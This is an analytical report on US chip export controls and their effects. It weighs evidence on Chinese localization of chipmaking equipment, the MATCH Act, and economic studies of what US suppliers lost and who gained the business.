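# Have US Chip Controls Produced Supply Chains Without US Technology? The Evidence

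## What "US-free" means, and two readings of the evidence

Since 2018 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and chip design software. Some of its rules also bind companies in third countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, when their products contain US parts or were made with US technology. Critics say the policy drives customers away from American suppliers, because Chinese firms fear losing access overnight and firms elsewhere learn that a US part can make their product subject to US law. Defenders say China had decided to replace foreign suppliers well before 2018 and is still far from doing so.

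People disagree partly because they use "US-free" to mean at least three different things. Telling these apart requires knowing a little about what goes into a chip and how US rules apply to foreign goods.

### What a chip depends on

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a silicon wafer. Machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it with light (lithography), etch part of it away, inspect the result and repeat the steps for the next layer. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Chris McGuire (2025) estimates that this equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab. Five toolmakers hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

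Each tool is assembled from subcomponents such as vacuum pumps, power generators and gas-delivery units. The United States and Japan are the largest suppliers of these, and toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from competing vendors. Tools also contain chips that another fab made with other tools, and this circularity matters a great deal legally. Before a fab makes a chip, engineers design it with electronic design automation (EDA) software, most of which comes from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA.

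### The rules, in the order they came

Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, dates the modern era of chip controls to April 2018, when Washington restricted sales of US-designed chips to the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE. Over the next two years the main instrument was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that may receive US items only under licence. Commerce added the memory maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018, Huawei in May 2019 and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, in December 2020. Because the list restricts only named organizations, a business can escape the restrictions if its listed owner sells it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government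 consortium in November 2020. Commerce never listed Honor, which went back to working with US firms.

The Entity List on its own covers only items that already fall under US law. In 2020 the Commerce Department brought more items under US law by widening the foreign direct product rule, which controls some goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. After that, a fab in Taiwan that used American machines needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei.

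The broadest change came in October 2022. The US Commerce Department extended its controls on the tools needed for advanced production from named firms to all of China, and it blocked all US tools, advanced or not, from advanced Chinese fabs. It also applied the US persons rule, which restricts how American citizens, residents and companies may support those fabs, regardless of where the goods they work on come from. US toolmakers stopped servicing machines there, on site and remotely.

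In 2023 Commerce added detail to the equipment rules and extended controls to Chinese design firms that use US EDA software. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own, narrower controls. In December 2024 Commerce applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. This version of the rule covers foreign tools that have any US content or contain even one chip made with US tools. Commerce exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

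The US has sometimes loosened its controls. In 2025 Commerce told EDA firms that they needed licences to sell to China, then dropped the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. Chinese chip designers' access to a basic tool became uncertain and was restored within months, for reasons unrelated to anything they had done.

### How a tool can leave US jurisdiction

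The de minimis rule covers the ordinary case of a foreign product with American parts. Most such products bound for China come under US law once controlled US content exceeds 25 percent of their value.

In an invented example, a Japanese etch tool sells for $4 million and contains $1.2 million of controlled US parts. The US share is 30 percent, so the maker needs a US licence to ship it to a Chinese fab on the Entity List. If the maker replaces $400,000 of American power generators with Japanese ones, the US share falls to 20 percent. Under this rule, the tool is then outside US jurisdiction, although it still contains $800,000 of US parts, and only Japanese law could block the sale.

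With the threshold at zero, that swap gains the maker nothing, because one remaining American valve has the same legal effect as $1.2 million of American parts. The maker must either accept US control or remove every American part. Even that may not be enough, because the tool's control board contains chips, and if the fab that made them used American deposition machines, the tool is still controlled under the direct product test. This is why McGuire calls the 2024 rule nearly impossible to design around. A toolmaker would have to remove US technology from the entire semiconductor supply chain, which McGuire says only China is trying to do.

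The US persons rule applies to people, so even if the Japanese maker managed to build a tool without any US technology, an American engineer would still need a licence to install it at an advanced Chinese fab. Industry sources told Allen, for his CSIS paper, that Chinese buyers now require both US and foreign toolmakers to remove US citizens from the supply chain and to ship from outside the United States.

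Because Japan is exempt from the December 2024 rule, the status of the hypothetical etch tool still depends on the 25 percent calculation. A bill now before Congress would end that. It was introduced in the House on 2 April 2026 and approved by the Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Under the text as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), allied countries that make chipmaking equipment would have 150 days to match US controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If an ally did not, Washington would impose the controls itself. They would cover foreign goods with any controlled US content, direct products of US technology, and anything containing chips presumed to have been designed or made with the help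 of US technology. The act would lapse after five years.

As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Semafor had reported in August that the White House opposed it. On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which was the last approval its backers needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By then, negotiators had replaced a ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a licence requirement. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the bill goes "way too far" and that his government would ask Washington not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

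### Three meanings of "US-free"

Whether these rules cover a tool does not depend on the brand's nationality. On a 2020 earnings call that CSIS quotes, KLA's chief executive said the company understood a new Commerce rule to affect the tools it made in California. KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore, so an American company's tool could fall outside a US rule. US rules could also cover a Japanese company's tool if it contained enough American parts.

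In its loosest sense, "US-free" means that a Chinese fab buys no US-branded products, such as tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, or American design software. Analysts can check this using purchasing records, toolmakers' revenue by region, and the localization rate, which is the share of equipment bought or installed in China that Chinese firms made. US export statistics are a poor guide because American toolmakers ship much of what they sell in China from factories outside the US.

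In a stricter sense, "US-free" means that the products other firms sell have no US content. A localization rate cannot show this, because an etcher from Naura, one of China's largest toolmakers, counts as Chinese even if its power generator came from Massachusetts. Checking for US content requires parts lists, teardowns or subcomponent makers' sales figures, and companies publish little of that information.

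In the strictest, legal sense, a supply chain is US-free if nothing about its parts, manufacturing history or staff brings it under US law. No statistical series measures this, so the evidence has to come from how companies behave when a rule changes, and there is little of it. McGuire, drawing on a congressional investigation, points out that US toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese fabs in the three months after the December 2024 rule took effect. That suggests the rule affected sales that American firms had been routing through overseas subsidiaries. It is weaker evidence about whether a determined Korean or Japanese firm could free itself from US jurisdiction.

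Most published numbers bear on the loosest sense, while the boldest claims on both sides tend to concern the other two.

### The design-out reading

The fullest case against the controls comes from a series of CSIS reports. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue that unusually broad and unilateral US limits have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to wean fabs off American tools, because buyers no longer trust US companies to keep supplying them. Chinese and third-country toolmakers get the orders instead. Since revenue pays for research, they expect the lost sales to erode the American lead, and they recommend limiting further unilateral controls and offering allies incentives to join multilateral ones.

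The series' opening report, by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, distinguishes two responses to the controls. Designing out means finding another source for a US technology. Designing around means inventing something that makes the US technology unnecessary. Their main example of designing around is advanced packaging, in which a firm joins several less capable chips so that they perform like a leading-edge one.

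The precedent for this reading is the commercial satellite industry. In 1999 the United States moved communications satellites onto its munitions list, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), where a single listed US component could make a whole foreign satellite subject to US export controls. European manufacturers responded by marketing "ITAR-free" satellites. This closely matches the etch tool example, in which a third-country firm removes American parts to escape American law. The precedent is weaker for a Chinese fab that buys a Chinese tool, since the fab may be worried about supply or following government policy. Satellite makers also did not face a rule that depended on which machines had made their chips.

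William Reinsch makes the argument more cautiously in *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, a CSIS column written two years after the October 2022 rules. He accepts that the controls did not change China's policy of developing its own technology, but he has no doubt that they accelerated it. He wrote that it was still "more of a mystery" whether they had led other countries to design out US technology. He also reports an emerging consensus that the controls had held China back in the short term, so his objection is mainly about the harm they do later.

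Applied Materials and Onto Innovation funded the equipment report and the packaging report. Both companies sell chipmaking equipment, and Applied Materials is one of the three US toolmakers whose sales in China the controls restrict. Their funding is a reason to check the argument's claims against data the industry did not pay for, though it does not make the argument wrong.

### The opposing reading

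Allen's paper came out of the same think tank, with funding from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. His main argument is that China sought self-sufficiency in chips before the US controls. A 2006 Chinese plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology, and a government roadmap of September 2015 set dated targets for localizing chipmaking equipment, including homemade extreme ultraviolet lithography machines (the most advanced kind, which only ASML makes) before 2030. China also came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment for making them, without being provoked by US export controls. Allen concludes that no change in US policy would persuade Beijing to give up the goal.

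Allen grants that the controls increased Chinese desire for local equipment, and his best evidence for this helps his opponents. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American suppliers that occupied more than 800 people full time, at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it had seen what happened to others. Allen argues that building local equipment takes more than desire. Until October 2022 Chinese toolmakers could generally still buy US subcomponents and hire American experts. The later rules took away much of that help, which made local equipment harder to develop.

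McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on export control policy at the White House and the State Department, so he is defending an approach he had a part in. He thinks the controls have slowed China and that their failures come from gaps. Allied firms can still service machines at China's most advanced fabs, sell those fabs many tools, and supply parts to Chinese toolmakers. He proposes suspending the 33-country exemption until allies match US rules, which is close to what the MATCH Act would do.

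### Where the readings part

Both camps think that US limits without matching allied ones shift business to third-country firms. Pete Ricketts, a Senate sponsor of the MATCH Act, makes the same complaint when he says the status quo "puts American companies last". But the camps propose different remedies. Reinsch and his co-authors would use incentives, while McGuire would assert US jurisdiction.

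Reinsch and Allen differ on whether the controls caused Chinese substitution beyond what China's own programme would have produced. Reinsch thinks they clearly accelerated it. Allen thinks they sped it up by giving China more motivation but also slowed it by cutting off foreign help, and that nobody can infer the net effect from a growth rate.

They also differ on who gained the sales that US firms lost. McGuire stresses backfill, in which third-country firms make the sales that US firms no longer can. Allied governments could stop this by changing their rules. Reinsch and his co-authors put more weight on gains by Chinese toolmakers. Orders that have gone to Chinese suppliers would be much harder to win back, whatever the Dutch or Japanese governments decided.

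The last disagreement is over whether anyone can replace the remaining US inputs, and how soon. If no one can, Washington can extend its jurisdiction a long way at little commercial cost, because customers have no other suppliers. If some of those inputs have substitutes, or soon will, each extension of the rules gives another foreign toolmaker a reason to pay for the substitutes.

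## How much of China's chipmaking equipment is Chinese, and why

Published estimates of the Chinese share of China's chipmaking equipment in 2025 range from 21 to 35 percent, excluding figures for particular types of tool, such as those for packaging and testing chips. The lower estimates are by value and the higher ones are probably by number of machines, although the sources explain their methods poorly. Since 2021 the share has roughly doubled by some estimates and nearly tripled by another.

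### The competing rates

*China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, by the French research firm Yole Group, covers the whole equipment market. *China Semicap* (Lin and Rasgon, 2026), from the equity research firm Bernstein, covers wafer-processing tools but not the machines that package and test finished chips. The research company MIR reports separate figures for these two groups, which appear in iFeng's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). The highest localization rates for equipment as a whole come from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as reported in the Chinese-language press and in TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). For 2023, Allen's CSIS paper gives both its own calculation and an earlier Bernstein estimate.

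| Source | What the rate covers | Localization rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yole Group | All chipmaking equipment | 8% (2021), 23.2% (2025) |
| MIR, cited by iFeng | Wafer-processing tools, by purchase value | 10% (2021), 21% (2025) |
| MIR, cited by iFeng | Packaging and test tools | 19% (2021), 36% (2025) |
| Lin and Rasgon | Wafer-processing tools | 16% (2024), 21% (2025) |
| CSIS | Purchases by customers operating in China, by value | 9.6% (2023) |
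| Bernstein, cited by CSIS | Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market | 15% (2023) |
| Industry association, cited by TrendForce | Equipment used in China | 25% (2024), 35% (2025) |

Comparing one row with another is risky. Bernstein estimates the Chinese share at 15 percent for 2023 and 21 percent for 2025, but combining the 9.6 percent figure for 2023 with the 35 percent figure for 2025 would suggest that the share more than tripled in two years.

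### How 23 and 35 percent can both be right

JiWei, a Chinese semiconductor research firm, offers an explanation of the gap for 2025. *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (Lee, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, reports JiWei's finding that Chinese tools accounted for about 23 percent of Chinese firms' spending on new equipment that year but 35 percent of the tools installed.

The two figures are consistent if Chinese tools are cheaper. Suppose fabs install 100 tools, 35 of them Chinese, and the 65 foreign tools cost $1 million each, or $65 million in total. For the Chinese tools to make up 23 percent of all spending, they would have to cost about $19.4 million together. That is an average of roughly $555,000 each, about 55 percent of the price of a foreign tool.

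That ratio is believable because lithography machines are among the most expensive tools in a fab and nearly all of them are foreign, which raises the average price of foreign tools. The ratio could hold even if a Chinese etcher sold for more than half the price of an American one.

Lee also describes the 35 percent as a share of the equipment already inside Chinese fabs, which is much harder to believe. The rate was 25 percent a year earlier, and a stock of machines built up over decades changes slowly. Fabs with 1,000 tools at the end of 2024, 250 of them Chinese, would have to add 667 tools in one year to reach 35 percent if half the new tools were Chinese, or 154 if all of them were. Scrapping old foreign machines would lower these numbers, but probably not by enough to make the claim plausible.

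So the 35 percent more likely describes tools that fabs installed during 2025, though *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) could be read either way. If the association's rates count new machines and Bernstein's measure spending on them, the average Chinese tool cost about 57 percent as much as a foreign one in 2024 and 49 percent in 2025. Those ratios are close enough for the two series to describe much the same purchases in different units, so this rough check favours the annual reading.

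This is still an inference. JiWei's two figures match Yole's and the association's so closely that JiWei may have taken one from each. If so, nobody has measured both shares on the same set of tools.

### Shares by type of tool

The overall rate is an average across tools at very different stages. Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* gives ranges for 2025, and the Chinese business site Huxiu published Bernstein's more exact estimates in *三重需求叠加，国产半导体设备企业迎来“黄金大年”* (2026). *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analyses 2025 sales and is the best source for shares of the world market.

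| Type of tool | Share in China (Yole Group) | Share in China (Bernstein, cited by Huxiu) | Share of world market (Dohmen and Feldgoise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing, which flattens the wafer between layers | Over 30% | 39% | 12.6% |
| Etch and clean | Over 30% | Etch 31%, clean 29% | 10.2% |
| Deposition | Over 30% | 27% | 9.8% |
| Measurement and inspection | About 12% | 10% | |
| Lithography | Under 5% | Almost none | 0.2% |

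TrendForce's article gives a much higher lithography rate, 18 percent. Part of the difference might come from counting machines instead of money, since Yole finds that Chinese lithography makers still focus on machines for packaging chips.

Chinese firms' largest gains in world market share in 2025 were in ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the wafer to change its electrical properties (up 2.8 percentage points), and in deposition equipment (up 2.4). They lost share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tools. Their sales of these tools may not have fallen, however, because world sales of test equipment grew 55 percent that year, according to Huxiu, as AI chips took longer to test.

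Chinese toolmakers sell mainly at home, so their share of the Chinese market is larger than their share of the world market. In 2023, by Allen's count, they supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China and 3.2 percent worldwide. China accounted for about 37 percent of world purchases in 2025, according to figures from the industry body SEMI cited by iFeng. If Chinese firms sold deposition tools only at home, Bernstein's figure of 27 percent of Chinese purchases would equal about 10 percent of the world market, almost exactly the share Dohmen and Feldgoise found.

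CSET builds the world figures from revenue that companies report to the research firm TechInsights. The data do not show where a tool was sold, and they leave out tools that a conglomerate makes only for itself. Huawei has set up equipment subsidiaries, so tools it makes for its own network of fabs could be missing from these shares and from Allen's.

### What a localization rate leaves out

At a localization rate of 23 percent, foreign toolmakers supply the other 77 percent of China's chipmaking equipment, and much of that isn't American. According to a Nikkei Asia analysis cited in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, China imported more than $42 billion in chip tools from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands from 2020 to 2025. If a Chinese fab replaced all its American machines with Japanese ones, the localization rate wouldn't change.

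A localization rate can also err in the other direction, because it counts a tool as Chinese regardless of where its parts come from. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography company, says Chinese suppliers provide more than 90 percent of the key components in its wafer-processing machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). A localization rate can neither confirm nor contradict the company's claim.

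Yole's figures imply that foreign toolmakers' sales in China grew even as the localization rate rose. Yole puts the Chinese market at $30.0 billion in 2021 and $46.7 billion in 2025. At its localization rates, Chinese toolmakers' sales rose from about $2.4 billion to $10.8 billion, and foreign sales rose from $27.6 billion to about $35.9 billion.

### The plan came before the controls

Allen argues that localization predates the controls, citing first the 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial plan. The roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply half the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre processes (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips) and half of all 90-nanometre lithography machines by 2020. By 2025, they were to supply 30 percent of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre processes and build immersion lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet.

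The roadmap's 30 percent target, as Allen quotes it, covered only equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre processes, while the 35 percent figure covers tools of every generation. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that the industry has beaten the plan, although several recent accounts, including CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, use the comparison that way. Allen found that Chinese equipment sales in 2023 were almost entirely for older processes, and Bernstein's analysts thought in September 2024 that China might miss its equipment targets.

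The state funded the plan early. China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, invested in the etch toolmaker AMEC in 2015. Allen also cites $1.3 billion of state support for Naura in 2021, before the October 2022 controls. That is weaker evidence, because the US had already restricted ZTE, Huawei and SMIC by 2021.

Growth in the localization rate is harder to interpret than either camp suggests. Huxiu puts the rate at 4 percent in 2017, and Yole and MIR put it at 8 to 10 percent in 2021 and 21 to 23 percent in 2025. The rate therefore rose by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year in the first four years and by about 3 or 4 points a year in the next four. But it grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 in the first period and 2 to 3 in the second, and a small rate that keeps doubling gains more points each time, with or without export controls. The estimates come from different sources, and the first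 period already includes the ZTE and Huawei restrictions, so they cannot show what the trend would have been without restrictions.

Allen's data on research spending support the same conclusion. Spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though growth slowed somewhat from about 2021.

Allen's most suggestive evidence comes from other industries. Solar equipment, which China came to dominate without any US export controls, is similar to chipmaking equipment but simpler, and Naura makes both. In electric cars, Tesla's Shanghai factory came to buy more than 95 percent of its parts locally, and the suppliers it helped develop now sell to its competitors. In both cases, Chinese firms learned a great deal through open trade. Allen cautiously concludes that a product's complexity predicts Chinese progress better than the presence of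 controls does.

These cases show that Chinese firms can displace foreign suppliers without export controls, but controls may still have made a difference for chip tools. Chinese fabs had good reason to avoid local machines, because a poor one can ruin wafers that have already been through hundreds of steps.

### What changed after 2022

The argument that the controls sped up China's shift to domestic equipment depends on those customers' earlier reluctance to buy it. The CSIS localization article, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, puts the Chinese share at only 10 to 15 percent before the controls, despite state support since 2014, because fabs saw little reason to buy Chinese tools. The controls then gave fabs and toolmakers a shared interest in domestic equipment. This explanation is convincing, but the article measures the subsequent surge with the association's figures of 25 and 35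 percent. It seems likely that those figures count machines and the earlier range measures spending, in which case part of the surge comes from the change of measure.

A former Naura employee told Reuters that fabs such as SMIC used to prefer American equipment and rarely gave Chinese firms a chance. After the 2023 restrictions they "had no choice but to work with domestic suppliers", according to the Reuters story in Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The story also reports that Naura developed replacements for worn electrostatic chucks, the parts that hold a wafer in place during processing, because Lam Research could no longer service some of its machines in China.

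China's share of world sales of polishing tools rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, the year after the broadest US controls. CSET considers it almost certain that the controls helped raise demand for Chinese tools. But Hwatsing accounts for nearly all of the gain in polishing tools, and state institutions had been backing the company since 2013.

The overall Chinese share of equipment fits the timing of the controls less well. Bernstein estimates that it rose only from 15 percent in 2023 to 16 percent in 2024, then reached 21 percent in 2025. If the 2022 and 2023 controls drove substitution, they did so with a delay. Stockpiling of foreign tools could explain the delay, since it would have held the Chinese share down while it lasted.

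### The 50 percent requirement

Beijing has also begun telling fabs to buy Chinese equipment. Three people told Reuters in late 2025 that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity had to show, through their procurement tenders, that at least half of their equipment would be Chinese. Authorities usually rejected applications that fell short, but they made allowances for supply problems and relaxed the requirement for advanced production lines. China has not published the rule. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026) cites a reported goal of 70 percent for older processes.

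The requirement cannot explain most of the growth since 2021, because officials had been applying it for only some months when Reuters described it. It could matter a great deal from 2026. Its effect depends partly on whether officials measure the Chinese share by number of tools or by spending, which Reuters's sources did not specify. If Chinese tools cost 55 percent as much as foreign ones, a fab that met the requirement by buying half its tools from Chinese makers would spend only about 36 percent of its equipment budget on them.

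The rule also makes it harder to assign blame for foreign toolmakers' lost orders. Reuters found that it pushed fabs towards local suppliers even where American, Japanese, Korean and European tools remained available. Reinsch could reasonably attribute those lost orders to US controls, since Beijing was responding to the risk of being cut off, while Allen could just as reasonably attribute them to the 2015 plan, since the rule finally gave Beijing a way to enforce it.

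### The boom of 2026

A third, more recent cause is rising demand for chips. China's two leading memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, are expanding at the same time, and AI investment is raising demand more widely. *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion as AI and memory boom* (Chen, 2026) attributes one of the industry's strongest growth cycles in years to both this demand and import substitution. Foreign toolmakers are short of capacity, so their Chinese customers face longer waits, and some fabs may now choose a Chinese machine simply because it will arrive sooner. According to Huxiu, China's equipment imports fell 12 percent in the first five months of 2026 even as its fabs expanded faster.

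*China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) found that, of ten listed Chinese toolmakers, nine increased revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not rise. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues* blames local firms undercutting one another. In Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, Wang Zhiyue, who runs a Chinese equipment industry association, describes dozens of firms with similar products fighting price wars.

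The design-out argument assumes that Chinese toolmakers will fund research with the sales they take from American firms. Thin margins weaken this argument because each sale funds less research, although state funds can make up some of the difference. Price wars also lower any localization rate measured by spending, so the spending figures may understate how many Chinese machines are going into fabs.

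No source separates the effect of US controls from the effects of Beijing's own programme and the AI boom. Doing so would require a Chinese equipment industry with the same subsidies and customers but no export controls, and none exists. The nearest substitute is to compare types of tool. Chinese firms have gained least in lithography, which has faced some of the longest-standing restrictions, beginning with the extreme ultraviolet machine that the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping to SMIC in 2019. But lithography machines are also the hardest tools to build, so the weak gains there are not clear evidence that controls hold localization back.

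## What US suppliers lost and who gained

A rising localization rate does not show how much American suppliers lost, because the Chinese market was growing at the same time. Crosignani, Han and colleagues measured the losses directly in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report revised in February 2025. It covers US suppliers of every kind, not just chip and equipment companies.

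### How the New York Fed study works

The economists used three Commerce Department lists: the Entity List, the Military End User List of organizations that might divert goods to armed forces, and the Unverified List of buyers whose use of the goods Commerce could not confirm. Together the lists contained 732 Chinese organizations, 235 of them universities and other institutions. The economists searched for these names in FactSet Revere, a database of which companies supply which others and when each relationship began and ended. They matched 92 of the organizations to suppliers.

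The economists count a US company as affected once Commerce lists one of its Chinese customers. They compare affected companies with US companies of similar size in the same industry that also export to China but have had no customer listed. They follow both groups from three years before the listing to three years after.

The results are differences between the affected firms and the comparison firms. If the affected firms' revenue grew by 2 percent and the comparison firms' revenue grew by 10 percent, the estimated effect would be a loss of about 8 percent, even though the affected firms' revenue had risen.

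This design removes the effect of anything that hit all exporters in an industry equally, such as the 2018 and 2019 tariffs. It would also remove much of the effect of the October 2022 rules, which restricted sales to China as a whole and so hit both groups. The company accounts end in 2022 and the data on supplier relationships end in the third quarter of 2023, so the study mainly measures what happens when Commerce lists individual customers.

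### What the suppliers lost

In the 20 days after a listing, affected suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent further than standard market models would predict. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across 156 suppliers.

The $130 billion is the fall in the affected suppliers' market value, not lost sales. An average loss of $857 million, or 2.5 percent, implies an average market value of about $34 billion. The median affected supplier had less than $2 billion in assets, so large companies must account for much of the total. The $130 billion also excludes any gains by competing US suppliers.

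The company accounts are more relevant to the design-out argument. Relative to the comparison firms, affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent. Their operating profit as a share of assets fell by a quarter of its average level. Banks also committed less in term loans to these suppliers, charged them more interest and lent for shorter periods. Capital spending did not fall, but the study did not measure research spending, which Reinsch and his co-authors worry about.

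Crosignani and colleagues dropped 17 of the 156 cases, which may make these losses look larger. Commerce often lists a Chinese group's subsidiaries one after another, and the economists excluded cases in which the supplier's share price had fallen more at a later listing than at the first. This tilts the sample toward first listings that investors took seriously. They report similar but noisier results when they include the dropped cases.

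Affected suppliers also lost Chinese customers that Commerce had not listed. They ended relationships with these customers 50 to 75 percent more often than the comparison firms did, and they formed fewer new relationships in China. The paper reports a 60 to 68 percent fall in new relationships, but converting its coefficients by the method it describes gives 38 to 41 percent.

The economists think suppliers were being cautious, since an unlisted customer might pass goods to a listed one or be listed next. Suppliers do have reason to worry about compliance. Applied Materials recorded a $253 million charge in fiscal 2026 to settle an export-control case with the Commerce Department, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). But FactSet's start and end dates do not show who ended a relationship. The record would look the same if a Chinese buyer had dropped its American supplier out of fear of future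 controls, as YMTC set out to do in 2019. The study therefore cannot separate its strongest possible evidence of design-out from American suppliers' own withdrawal.

The suppliers did not make up for these losses with new customers elsewhere. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant increase in customers in the United States, Europe or allied Asian countries over three years. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* also reports that suppliers failed to find new buyers, but it relies on the 2024 version of the same study, so it is not independent evidence.

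The estimated fall in total customers, about 13 percent, is more than the average affected supplier would have lost if every Chinese customer had left, since Chinese companies made up only 9.4 percent of its customers. The estimate is uncertain, with a range from almost nothing to about 24 percent. If the true figure is near 13 percent, affected suppliers must also have fallen behind in other markets, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with export controls.

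### Where the listed firms went instead

The study also found that Chinese firms that Commerce listed ended relationships with US suppliers more often than other Chinese firms did, and formed roughly 50 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, which suggests that Chinese companies replaced many of the American ones. These estimates are based on only 211 yearly observations of listed firms.

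Firms in third countries also seem to have gained. Companies in US-allied countries that already supplied a listed Chinese firm saw revenue rise 14 to 17 percent relative to similar companies. Across all countries outside the United States, the gain was under 5 percent and was not statistically significant once the economists compared firms of similar size. Profits did not rise significantly in either group.

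The pattern is consistent with backfill, since firms in allied countries are the most likely to make close substitutes for American products. But the study uses each company's total revenue, not its sales to the listed customer, so the extra revenue could have come from elsewhere.

Crosignani and colleagues cite ASML as a company that sold more to listed Chinese firms while American companies could not. ASML is a poor example of backfill in the narrow sense, because none of the three large US toolmakers makes competing lithography machines. Tokyo Electron would be a better example, since it competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research in etch and deposition.

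FactSet records which companies trade with each other, so it cannot show whether a replacement supplier's products have US content. This is its most important limit for assessing whether supply chains have formed without US technology.

### A study that found no fall in exports

Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, found no evidence in trade statistics that export controls reduced US sales of controlled products to China. Their discussion paper, from Hitotsubashi University in Japan, uses monthly US exports to 231 countries from 2017 to 2021. They compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products elsewhere. Five of six versions of the main test showed no significant difference, and in the sixth China's purchases were slightly higher.

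It is hard to tell which exports are controlled because export rules and customs statistics use different product codes. The economists matched the codes by hand, with a German government table and with software that compares the wording of product descriptions. Under their broadest match, 40 percent of US exports to China count as controlled, but only 0.72 percent of US exports to China in 2022 were shipped under a Commerce licence. Some controlled goods do not need a licence, but the gap is so large that most of the trade they counted as controlled was probably unrestricted.

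The economists suggest that exporters may have stopped selling restricted items but sold more unrestricted items under the same customs code, as buyers prepared for future controls. Total exports under that code could then show no drop even if exports of the restricted items fell sharply.

The main test is also weak at detecting change over time. The US list of controlled products barely changed between 2017 and 2021, so the test mostly measures whether China buys fewer of those products than other countries do. In a stricter version that tracks each product's exports to each country, exports of controlled products to China were unusually high from the third quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2020. This period came after the ZTE restrictions and around the listing of Huawei, when Chinese firms had good reason to stock up.

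The New York Fed study and the trade study can both be right, because the first measures suppliers and the second measures products. Suppose two American chip firms each sell $100 million of chips to China. Commerce lists a customer of the first firm, which loses $10 million in orders, and an unlisted Chinese company buys $10 million more from the second. US exports are still $200 million, so a trade study finds no decline. But a comparison of the two firms puts the first one's sales 18 percent below the second's, although they fell only 10 percent. If this happened often, the New York Fed study overstates the loss to American industry as a whole, and the trade study misses losses at particular companies.

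Neither study says much about the period since October 2022.

### Tools that ship from outside the United States

US export statistics have a more basic problem for chipmaking equipment, because they leave out tools that US companies ship from other countries. Allen's CSIS paper compares the three large US toolmakers' total equipment sales in China, wherever the tools shipped from, with US exports of such equipment to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and, using estimated sales, 3.1 times in 2024.

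If a toolmaker sold $1 billion of equipment in China in both 2016 and 2024, those ratios would mean that its US exports fell from about $909 million to $323 million. Its Chinese customers would have bought the same amount in both years, but US trade data alone would show a 65 percent fall, which a reader could mistake for a loss of customers.

Industry sources told Allen that toolmakers initially moved shipments abroad to legally avoid controls that covered only exports from US soil. KLA and Applied Materials have since committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam Research has built its largest factory in Malaysia. The ratio nearly doubled between 2021 and 2024, and that timing supports the sources' explanation.

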